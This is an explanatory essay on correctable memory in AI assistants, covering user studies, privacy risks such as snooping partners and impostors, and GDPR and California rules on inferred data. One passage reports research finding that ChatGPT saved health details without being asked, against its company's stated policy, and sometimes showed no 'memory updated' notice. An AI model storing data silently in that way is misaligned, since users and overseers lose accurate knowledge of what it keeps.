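Ten graduate students played the part of information analysts. Each researched two subjects, school shootings and contaminated food, using the editable profile for one and a version with a hidden profile for the other. They had 15 minutes per subject in each of two sessions, and the second session included newer articles. The researchers then checked what the students had collected:

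| | Profile hidden | Profile editable |
|---|---|---|
| Collected articles that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, school shootings | 78% | 71% |
| Main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |

Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. One student removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of the top 20 articles on that student's lists were relevant. Two other students on the same subject changed nothing and got 94% and 100%. Removing words seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding them.

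Ten people are too few to show how much harm editing does. Someone with poor recommendations also has more reason to edit, so part of the link between edits and bad results may come from bad results prompting edits. That wouldn't explain why the editable version did worse overall, because the researchers assigned the two versions at random. But with so few people, a couple of badly damaged profiles can change the average a lot.

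The students don't seem to have noticed the damage. They gave the editable version 3.9 out of 5 for overall experience, against 3.4 for the other, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. (The paper also describes the scale as running from 1 for "extremely" to 5 for "not at all", which would reverse the preference if it isn't a slip.)

Many of them complained that the top of the list kept repeating news they already knew. They couldn't mark news as already known in the profile, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some removed words to push those articles down. A student who removed "spinach" because she had read enough about it would also have pushed down new reports of an outbreak linked to spinach.

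Ahn and colleagues hoped that immediate feedback would help users learn from their mistakes. In an earlier study by Waern, users saw the effect of their edits only after a delay. They often improved poor profiles but typically harmed good ones, and couldn't tell which kind they had. In *NewsMe*, another Pittsburgh study from 2007, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky also advised caution with profile editing.

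### What YouTube's buttons changed

YouTube users can object to a recommendation with buttons such as "Not interested". In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested these controls.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. For each person, the extension randomly set the button either to send YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or to do nothing. A further group had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video. Research assistants compared rejected videos with later recommendations in about 44,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model assessed the rest. A recommendation counted as bad if it resembled a video the participant had rejected.

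Mozilla's summary of *Does This Button Work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

According to MIT Technology Review (2022), controls that let users give YouTube an order work better than those that let them express a sentiment. But even the best control let most of the unwanted videos through. Some respondents said that blocking one channel just brought recommendations from similar ones, according to Gizmodo. DataEthics reports in *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* that 39.3% of respondents to Mozilla's survey felt the controls had no effect at all.

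Mozilla's definition of a bad recommendation is strict. Mozilla acknowledges that a person who rejects one cookery video may still like cookery, and that YouTube has some reason to keep offering such videos if she keeps watching them.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from simulated users. Automated accounts watched videos on a topic and then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of recommendations on the topic. The studies measured different things, but differences in how the button was used probably explain much of the gap. A program that clicks every time sends a consistent signal, whereas a person may click once and then watch something similar the next evening.

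Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States. Of these, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations. So about 46% of all respondents had used the control that worked best in the simulation.

### What carries over to a written profile

Editing should be easier in a written profile than it was in YourNews, where the students had to guess how removing one of 100 words would change a ranking. The word "spinach" is neither true nor false, but "Does not fly" is a statement about the traveller's life, and she knows better than anyone whether it is still true. The students were also researching subjects chosen for the experiment, so they weren't really correcting a profile of themselves.

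However, a single sentence can do more damage than a single keyword. YourNews based its recommendations on many keywords, while an assistant may exclude every flight because of one note. Correcting that note therefore has a larger effect, whether the correction is good or careless. If the traveller replaces "does not fly" with "loves flying", the assistant may suggest flights for a journey that takes two hours by train.

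She will also find it harder to tell whether her edit worked. YourNews re-sorted its list after every change, and its users still didn't realise their results had got worse. An assistant normally leaves its earlier answers unchanged, so she won't see the effect until she asks for another trip.

Mozilla's figures may be a poor guide to how often people would notice an assistant's wrong belief about them, because YouTube users saw the videos they didn't want, while the traveller never sees the missing flights.

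The survey by Liu and colleagues is more directly relevant, because people can't use a memory page they don't know about. The complaint about similar channels is also relevant, because correcting "does not fly" may leave "prefers rail" in place, just as blocking a channel may leave YouTube's broader guess about a user's interests unchanged.

### What users think an assistant has stored

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about assistants that store facts from conversations and retrieve them later, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. The participants were 19 to 27 years old and came from fields such as engineering, design and the social sciences. The researchers interviewed them online, then sorted their answers into themes.

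Participants disagreed about what ChatGPT's memory is. Some thought it lasted only as long as one chat. Others believed the company fed their conversations back into the model's training data. A third group came closer, describing a system that summarises a conversation or picks out points to keep. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

How users think an assistant's memory works affects how they try to fix its errors. One participant said the assistant kept changing their code to fit a requirement from early in the work, so they started again in "a completely new environment". This works if the requirement was only in the old chat, but the requirement may reappear in the new one if the assistant has stored it as a belief about the user.

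Users who suspect that a control does nothing also have little reason to use it. One participant could delete a memory on the screen but doubted that the company would delete it from its database.

Between them, the participants asked for ways to:

- decide what the assistant stores, before or just after it writes an entry
- see which old memory a new one has replaced, and approve the change if the two conflict
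- sort entries into categories, edit them, and set some to expire
- choose which memories apply to a task, and see which ones the assistant used
- see what the assistant has inferred and how confident it is, and delete the inference

The interviewees wanted different amounts of control. One wanted to write the memories without the model rewording them, and another wanted no memory at all, so that every task would be independent. Since the interviews, companies have added some of what the interviewees asked for, such as sources beneath an answer.

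People who ask for a control in an interview may not use it. One participant complained that ChatGPT doesn't tell users which memory it used, but had also "never opened the management interface". Several others had little or no experience with the feature, so their requests are partly guesses about what they would need. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sample was also young and well educated. The interviews are good evidence of the misunderstandings a memory page has to overcome, but 18 people are too few to show how common each one is.

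### From opening the page to a better plan

To measure how well a memory page works, researchers could put a few wrong entries into people's assistants, with their consent, and follow what happens. A wrong belief stops affecting the user only if she gets through every step:

share of errors fixed = opens the page × spots the error × writes a good correction × correction carries through

Each factor is the share of cases that get past that step, out of those that reached it. Suppose that half of users open the page, 60% of those spot the error, and 90% of those write a good correction. Suppose also that a correction removes 64% of the belief's effect, as in the earlier example with three accounts. Then

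0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.64 ≈ 17%

These numbers are invented, but they show where improvements would matter. If every correction carried through completely, the result would rise to 27%. If everyone opened the page and nothing else changed, it would rise to 35%, so better software for propagating corrections can't make up for people not visiting the page.

The researchers should also count the true entries that people delete or make wrong, because the news studies suggest that these mistakes could cancel out some of the gain. Someone other than the users should judge the later answers, because YourNews users were satisfied with results that were objectively worse.

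Even a user who opens the page may miss the error. The 80 people who donated their ChatGPT data to Dash and colleagues averaged about 26 saved memories each. A user could read that many in a few minutes, but a list that grows for years becomes tedious, especially if nearly every entry is right. For large user models, Kay recommends an overview with more detailed views beneath it. She also warns that users may not know some of the terms in their models. She gives the example of a mathematics student who finds an entry for "minuend", the number from which one subtracts another.

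A summary is shorter but can be too vague to correct. A traveller might agree that she "enjoys unhurried travel" with no way to tell that the assistant treats this as a reason to leave out flights.

If she starts from a bad answer instead, she has to work out which entry caused it. A suggestion to take three trains could come from "does not fly", "prefers rail", "has a tight budget" or "worries about emissions". If she deletes entries one at a time to see what changes, she could lose a true one. And if "does not fly" and "prefers rail" are each enough to exclude flights, removing either one alone changes nothing, so she may wrongly conclude that neither caused the bad answer.

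### Users who are wrong about themselves

People also put false information into a model. Kay mentions users who fill it with inaccurate information, and students who over- or underrate their own knowledge. She proposes recording whether each belief came from what the user said or what the system observed, so that the software can treat the two kinds differently.

Suppose a user writes on her memory page that she goes to the gym four times a week, while her calendar shows about one visit a month. Her entry may describe a goal rather than a habit. If she asks for a training plan, the assistant should probably respect that goal. If she asks whether an annual membership is worth the money, it should go by the calendar, because the answer depends on how often she actually goes. An assistant that stores only "goes to the gym four times a week" can't tell the two apart, so it needs separate entries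 for the goal and the habit.

But observed behaviour shouldn't automatically override what the user says. For example, the traveller's train bookings are no reason to reject "I can fly again", because the assistant had shown her only trains. When her words and actions conflict, the assistant can ask her about it if the answer would change the plan, and otherwise take her word for it.

### A settings page or a correction at the moment of use?

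A system can let people correct a belief when it affects something in front of them, rather than making them go to a settings page. *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext* (2002) describes an early example called Tutor/ADAPT. Users could see which parts of the system's model of them had shaped the web page they were reading, and could change the model at any time.

The students who tried YourNews could see their whole profile beside the news, and when they pointed at a headline, a small window showed the important words in that article. In interviews afterwards, they said that seeing the words for each article was more useful than seeing the whole profile. That is the opinion of ten people about keywords, but it makes sense, because a particular article gives the user something to judge the words against.

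| | Settings page | Correction at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the user | She has to think of it herself | An answer that names the belief |
| What she can check | Everything the page shows | Only the beliefs the assistant names |
| When she sees the effect | At her next related request | At once, if the assistant answers again |
| Best suited to | Clearing out old beliefs after a big change, such as a move | Finding the belief behind a particular answer |
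| Main weakness | People forget about it or never find it | It interrupts, and it can't reveal a belief the assistant doesn't name |

If the answer names the note that excluded flights, the traveller doesn't have to remember the page, search the list or guess which entry was responsible. She is already thinking about the journey, so she can also tell straight away that the belief is out of date.

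The control has to make clear how long a correction applies. "Include flights" could mean for this trip or from now on. An assistant that assumes the first will leave flights out again at Christmas, while one that assumes the second may erase a lasting preference because of a single exception. Two buttons would let the user choose. Selecting "from now on" should also change the stored entry, because that worked better than a spoken retraction in the tests by Mao and colleagues.

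This approach doesn't work as well when the user isn't watching. An agent that books a journey overnight gives her no chance to object before it pays. It would have to stop and ask before making a purchase that depends on a doubtful belief, or at least choose a ticket she can cancel.

A settings page is still the better place to remove a belief before it does any harm. Someone who has just separated from a partner may want to delete every mention of that person at once, without waiting for each one to come up in an answer. But for errors that the user doesn't suspect, correcting them when the agent uses them seems more promising, because it takes the user much less effort.

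### The case for leaving the work to the system

Automatic updating requires no effort from the user. Even Kay, who argued for user control more than anyone else quoted here, accepted that people might go for very long periods without using it and that some would prefer the system to take charge. The news studies strengthen the case for automatic updating, since they found that people can make a good profile worse without noticing. A background process can also check every entry as often as necessary, which no user will do by hand.

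The agent will miss a change it has no evidence of, such as a recovery the traveller never mentions. The interviews also suggest that people will want to know what the agent has changed. One participant worried that an update could overwrite earlier information with something untrue.

Kay thought systems should include the controls even if users seldom look at their model, because "when they choose to take control, this should be possible". An assistant can follow the same principle by updating what it has evidence for and asking about a doubtful belief only when a mistake would remove a good option. With no trip planned in July, the traveller would get no question about flying until October, when she asks how to get to her sister's.

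## What does showing these beliefs cost in privacy, and what does the law require?

If the traveller can open a page and find "does not fly", so can anyone else with access to her account. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a place where a user can "quickly glean the highlights" of the information the system has about her, and a jealous partner could use it to do the same.

### One page instead of hundreds of chats

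Someone who picks up a user's unlocked phone can already read her old chats, but would have to guess which ones to open. With a summary of what the agent believes about her, they wouldn't have to guess. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025), a study of how to detect snooping by partners, assumes an intruder with shared or frequent access to the phone and little technical skill. That person couldn't break into a company's servers but could easily open a settings page.

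Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to see how much health information such a reader might find. A language model flagged 41% of the entries as health-related. The privacy risk is smaller than this suggests, because most of the flagged entries (62%) contained details such as age, gender or occupation, and the same model rated 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. The categories for symptoms, stigmatised conditions, patient identifiers and named clinics or doctors add up to 515 entries, or about 7% of the total.

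Some entries combine facts that would reveal little separately. In one example, whose details the researchers changed to protect the user, a single record says that someone is 52, runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. Suppose 500,000 people live in the region, of whom one in 70 is 52, one in 50 runs a farm and one in 100 attends such a programme. If these facts are independent of each other, the number of people who fit all of them is:

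500,000 × 1/70 × 1/50 × 1/100 ≈ 1.4

A stranger who found this record with no name on it could probably work out whose it was. That person's partner would already know, and would learn about the depression from reading it.

Zaman and Hoque argue that saved memories increase these risks by condensing scattered remarks. Their risk scores don't show this directly, since about 3.6% of both the saved memories and the full conversations scored high or extreme. But a saved memory is much shorter than a conversation, so the sensitive part takes less time to find.

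Employers can also read what an agent believes about their employees. According to Anthropic, the owner of a company's Claude account can't view or edit an employee's individual memories, but administrators can export them with the conversation history.

Courts can also demand records. An interviewee in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) pointed out that the law protects some communication between human partners from compelled testimony, while the status of conversations with an AI is unclear. Deleting a record may not keep it out of a lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.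 A court could make a similar order about memory records.

### Impostors who ask for a copy

Someone without the user's password can try asking the company for the data. European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and the company has to decide whether the person asking is who they claim to be.

With his fiancée's consent, the security researcher James Pavur requested her personal data in her name from about 150 organisations (Pavur and Knerr, *GDPArrrrr*, 2019). Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% sent it without properly checking who was asking, and another 16% wanted identification that would have been easy to forge. The data he received included her Social Security number and records of her train journeys and hotel stays. *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (Di Martino and colleagues, 2019) reports a separate test in which 15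 of 55 organisations gave personal data to an impostor.

Neither study included AI assistants, and companies may have tightened their checks since. But an assistant's records would be more useful to an impostor than a hotel's, because they could contain a user's journeys, hotel stays and the reasons for both. Stricter checks can also reduce privacy, because a user who sends a scan of her passport to prove her identity gives the company another sensitive document.

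### Histories that keep the old belief

Source links and change histories let the user check where a belief came from and whether her correction lasted, but they also keep a record of what she corrected. Suppose a woman planning to leave her partner, Tom, changes "lives with Tom" to "looking for a flat of her own". A dated history like Gemini's could show Tom when she made the change. In ChatGPT, a source link under an answer about rents could take him to the chat where she first discussed leaving.

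Deleting the history would protect her from Tom, but then she could not tell whether a background update had restored the old entry. The system could instead delete the old wording after a few weeks and keep only the date of the change and whether she or the system made it. That would usually be enough to check a correction.

Keeping a deleted belief from coming back is harder than deleting it. If the chat it came from remains, the system needs an instruction not to draw the same conclusion again, and an instruction such as "do not assume that the user is pregnant" reveals almost as much as the belief itself. The user could delete the chat as well, but would lose everything else in it.

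### Corrections that reveal the reason

The most accurate correction may also reveal the most private information. "Avoided flights while recovering from ear surgery; can fly again since August" prevents misunderstandings, but it discloses the surgery on a page that previously mentioned only a travel restriction. "Can fly again" is enough for the October trip. In March, the reason would have helped the assistant judge how long to apply the restriction, but the traveller gains little from recording the surgery once the restriction has ended.

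Some users protect themselves by telling the assistant less. Participants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues worried that an assistant could combine details to identify them. Some withheld information or made it vaguer, and others avoided the memory feature. A companion-chatbot user quoted in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found the bot's stored memories of trauma and social anxiety so distressing that they thought it best "not to add any more memories".

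These precautions can cause errors. A user who names a neighbouring city instead of her own will get restaurant suggestions for the wrong place, and she can only fix that by giving up the protection.

### Other people in the profile

Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. In its announcement of shared memory, Claude knows who a user's manager is and how she likes updates written. The manager may not know about this record and can't open the page to correct it. If Claude wrongly remembers that she dislikes detail, the employee's updates will give her too little, and neither of them may realise why.

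The traveller's sister is in the same position. To plan the visit, the assistant may store her address, her working hours and perhaps the reason she moved there. The traveller can correct these facts if she knows they're wrong, but the more complete and readable her page is, the more it serves as a file on her sister. When Jarin and colleagues tested Gemini's emails, the details it disclosed included a mother's maiden name.

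The problem is greater for people who handle other people's information at work. OpenAI tells healthcare organisations not to enter patients' protected health information when they use ChatGPT's improved memory, because its standard agreement under US health privacy law doesn't cover the feature. OpenAI turns the feature off by default in these organisations' workspaces.

### Sensitive beliefs: hidden, shown or never stored

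Users have the most to fear from onlookers seeing beliefs about their health, sexuality, religion or money, but they may also have the most reason to correct such beliefs when they are wrong. Suppose a user asks questions about alcoholism on behalf of a friend, and the assistant concludes that she has a drinking problem herself. Leaving this belief off the memory page would spare her embarrassment if a colleague saw her screen. But the assistant could still leave wine bars out of its suggestions, and she would have no entry to correct.

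This could happen in ChatGPT because the details OpenAI calls "unsuitable for the summary" may include sensitive ones, and ChatGPT can still use details the summary leaves out.

By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive information on topics such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save such information, it shows a notice that lets the user turn sensitive topics on. It then shows a notice whenever it saves sensitive information. If the user turns the setting off again, Claude removes the sensitive items from memory. Claude won't save some kinds of information even on request, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

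The table compares these approaches with a possible design that shows only the category until the user enters a PIN:

| How the system handles a sensitive belief | What an onlooker sees on the page | Can the user correct it? | Can it affect later answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't store it (Claude's default) | Nothing | There is no entry to correct | Yes, if the assistant finds it in an old chat |
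| Stores it but leaves it out of the summary (possible in ChatGPT) | Nothing | Only if she suspects that it exists | Yes |
| Stores and shows it (Claude, if the user opts in) | The belief | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the category and hides the details behind a PIN | "Health: two items" | Yes, with the PIN | Yes |

California's privacy regulations contain a compromise similar to the one in the last row. When a consumer asks what a business knows about her, the business must not send her Social Security number, account password or certain other risky details, but it must tell her that it holds that type of information. A partner who saw "Health: two items" on a memory page would still learn something, though much less than from the entries themselves.

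Claude's default seems better than leaving stored beliefs off the page, because it avoids hidden entries that the user can't correct. But it makes the assistant less useful. In Anthropic's example, a user who opts in can have Claude take her gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes. Axios describes a user who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, and ChatGPT added a fifth based on lab results the user had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed.

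The default also doesn't remove sensitive information from old chats, which Claude can search on paid plans. And an entry can reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. "Needs hotels with step-free access" suggests a disability, and "buys from a halal butcher" suggests a religion.

A system may not follow its company's rule about sensitive topics. In February 2024, OpenAI told Axios that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. Zaman and Hoque, whose data run to February 2026, found user requests for only 4.6% of the entries they examined, or about 327. Even if all those requests had been for the 515 more sensitive health entries, ChatGPT would have saved the other 188 without being asked. The researchers may have missed some requests, because they searched for phrases such as "remember this" in four languages. In their trials, ChatGPT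 also didn't always show its "memory updated" notice. No independent study seems to have tested Claude's new default yet.

### Which protections help?

Asking for a PIN or fingerprint before showing the page would stop a casual onlooker. In *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a request on OpenAI's forum, a user notes that a logged-in phone is the weak point. Two-factor authentication protects the login but not a session that is already open. The stronger sign-in requirements in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, which are meant to prevent account takeovers, have the same limit.

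In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which users open with a four-digit PIN or, on a phone, with face recognition. Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* says they are mainly for hiding conversations from people nearby or from someone the user hands her phone to. According to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT remembered from it earlier. If a user locks the March conversation, ChatGPT's ordinary memory could therefore still contain "does not fly". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Locked Chats feature is useful, but the padlock isn't foolproof* adds that old shared links to a locked chat still work.

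To protect beliefs as well as chats, the lock would have to cover the memory page, the sources under answers, and questions such as "What do you know about me?" The forum user also asks for the lock to cover such questions.

Storing memory on the user's own device reduces what the company can lose in a breach or hand to a court. The user who wanted to stop adding memories was worried about storage, and another person quoted in the same study was looking for a companion that runs on a local model. But a partner with access to the phone could still read the memory. If the model runs on a company's servers, the device also has to send the relevant records with each request. Kumari's *AI memory explained* reports that Apple says it processes requests on the device where possible and doesn't keep the data it sends to its servers for larger models. A software executive quoted in the same article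 says that users can rarely verify whether a deletion has reached every layer of a system. A technically skilled user could at least check the files on her own device.

Separate memories limit where an agent can use a belief. With OpenAI's project-only memory, chats inside a project and chats outside it can't draw on each other. A user could keep her therapy notes in one project and her job applications in another. Someone with her phone could still open both, so the separation does more to keep her therapy notes out of answers about jobs than to protect her from snooping. It also makes corrections harder, because she has to correct a belief in each project that stores it.

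Deleting records after a short time prevents anyone from reading them later. As with expiry dates, though, a single time limit would also delete lasting facts such as a nut allergy. Change histories and deleted entries are better suited to short limits, because the assistant doesn't need them to answer questions.

Besides not storing sensitive beliefs about a user, a company could go further and tell the model not to infer them at all. The model may still internally guess a user's religion or sexual orientation as it reads her message. Such an instruction does little harm when the trait rarely helps the model give a better answer, but it can be dangerous for health, since an assistant that ignores signs of an allergy may recommend something harmful.

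I would combine Claude's default with a lock that users can turn on for sensitive topics, and keep old wording in the change history for only a few weeks. This would still do little to help the sister or the manager.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The duty falls on the company, so it applies even if the traveller never opens her memory page.

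She also has rights that she can use herself:

| GDPR article | What it gives her | What it could mean for "does not fly" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A copy of her data, and information such as why the company uses it, who receives it and how long it will be kept | She sees the note |
| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | The note becomes "can fly again", or gains its missing condition |
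| 17 | Erasure on certain grounds, for instance when the data is no longer necessary or she withdraws her consent | The company deletes the note |

The company normally has a month to respond. If it reasonably doubts who is asking, it can request more information to confirm her identity, a safeguard against impostors like Pavur. It can refuse to erase data in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim.

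Under Article 15(4), a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. If several people share an account, a full copy could reveal one person's medical history to another, so the company may have to remove parts of it. Under the GDPR's preamble, these protected rights can include trade secrets, but a company shouldn't use such concerns to refuse all information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit checks, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

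### Opinions and inferences as personal data

The Court has treated opinions about a person as that person's personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, and that the comments were also the examiner's. Likewise, an entry about the traveller's sister could be the personal data of both the traveller and her sister.

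The Court also held that Nowak couldn't use the right of correction to change his wrong answers, because the script was an accurate record of what he knew on the day. By the same reasoning, the traveller's March chat is an accurate record of what she said in March. The saved memory "does not fly" is different because the assistant uses it as a fact about her today. She could ask the company to correct the memory, but she could only ask it to erase the chat.

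Inferred beliefs are covered too. In *FF v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the Court said that personal data includes information a company produces by processing other data, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. A belief such as "prefers rail" seems to fit that description. However, in *YS and others* (2014), the Court decided that an official's legal analysis of a residence application wasn't itself personal data, although it contained some. An assistant's reasoning about how to plan a trip might or might not be personal data under these rulings.

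In the 2023 case, a credit agency had sent the applicant a summary of his data, and the Court ruled that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. A memory summary that leaves things out would therefore not fully answer a formal request. A formal request can also reveal where a belief came from, as it did for the users who donated their ChatGPT data to Dash and colleagues.

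Inferences can also count as sensitive data, which companies may process only under stricter conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. In *OT* (2022), the Court considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to go online with the name of a spouse or partner. It held that the name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation and so counted as sensitive data. A stored note such as "visits her wife's parents at Christmas" could be sensitive for the same reason. An opt-in like Claude's is one way to ask for consent, but it doesn't help if the system classifies the note as "holidays" and doesn't recognize it as sensitive.

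In *Deldits* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered how much a person must reveal to get a record corrected. A transgender refugee had asked the Hungarian asylum authority to correct the gender in its register. The Court ruled that the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but couldn't require proof of surgery. The user's own word should normally be enough to correct an assistant's beliefs about travel or food.

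The law is less clear about propagating corrections. Article 19 requires a company that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That would cover another company that had received "does not fly", but the article doesn't mention conclusions the first company drew from that note, such as "prefers rail". If such a conclusion is personal data in its own right, the duty of accuracy applies to it too. No court seems to have decided whether an assistant must find and correct the conclusion after the user corrects its source.

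### California's right to correct

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers' right to know what a business holds about them also covers inferences the business generated itself.

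A business decides whether contested information is accurate by looking at all the circumstances, and it may ask for documents. It can delete the information instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the consumer or if she agrees to it. For the traveller, deletion would be a poor substitute, because the old belief could come back. The regulations include an example of an error returning, in which a business corrects a record and then receives the old error again from a data broker.

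### Correcting the profile and correcting the model

These rights are easiest to apply to a memory store, where a company can find and change an entry. Facts that a model learned in training are spread across its weights, with no entry to edit. According to draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quoted by Jarin and colleagues, correcting or erasing such data may require retraining or even deleting the model.

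In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it would also affect other information about the same person. If the public figure had an account and told ChatGPT his real birthday, ChatGPT might remember it and give him the right date, but other users could still get the wrong one.

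The two kinds of record can also mix. OpenAI may use chats and memories from a personal account to improve its models unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Correcting a memory wouldn't undo training that had already taken place. A model probably won't learn one traveller's habits from a single note, but she can't check whether it has.

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Companies therefore have a harder time arguing that a model contains no personal information, but correcting that information is still a technical problem.

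### Guidance on agents and changes to the GDPR

In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a risk. It also warns that agents may infer sensitive information unintentionally and that the complexity of agents can make it harder for people to use their rights. The report sets out early thinking and isn't formal guidance. Spain's data protection agency followed in February with guidance on agentic AI that discusses agents' memory.

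The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus. One would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Another would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information counts as personal only for a company that can identify the person. An assistant's provider usually can, so this change might matter less for memory pages than for data passed on to others. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

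An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 sets new procedures for handling cross-border GDPR complaints from April 2027, but doesn't change users' rights under Articles 15 to 17. The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did change the right of access. A company answering a request has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search. How far it must search old chats and background summaries for beliefs about one person could depend on how courts interpret "reasonable and proportionate".

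### A proposal to require editable memory

In December 2025, Feng, Kim and colleagues proposed regulating what users see and control in AI agents (*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*). They examined 22 systems and identified six features that regulators could require, including a memory that users can inspect, add to, change and delete. They also want rules on how many clicks it takes to reach the controls, so that users can find them easily.

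Feng and colleagues model their proposed legal requirement for memory controls on marketing email law, which in several countries requires an unsubscribe button. Requiring the button also makes the company build the function behind it, since the button is useless otherwise. Many developers already let users edit memory because it makes their products better. Feng and colleagues still favour a legal requirement because a company could otherwise remove the controls for convenience or under market pressure.

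The comparison with unsubscribe buttons is weak because a person who unsubscribes can tell whether the emails stop, but the traveller can't see which flights the assistant leaves out. A company could meet the requirement with an editable page that shows only a fraction of what the assistant uses, as several pages in the FORGETMENOT audit did. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to check that a required feature behaves as expected. For memory, that would mean testing the assistant's plans as well as its page.

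Limiting the number of clicks needed to reach the page could also conflict with privacy. Fewer steps would make it easier for a user's partner to read the page, so the rule would need an exception for a PIN. Controls can have unwanted effects too, as profile editing did in YourNews. Feng and colleagues recognise this risk in general and call for tests of how new interface rules affect users.

They also advise regulators to start with features that companies have little incentive to build. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already have a memory page, so by that standard it wouldn't come first. Companies have less incentive to show every belief the assistant uses or to make sure corrections take effect, since few users would notice if either was missing. A rule could require both directly and leave the page design to the company. It would also cover assistants that search old chats instead of keeping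 a list.
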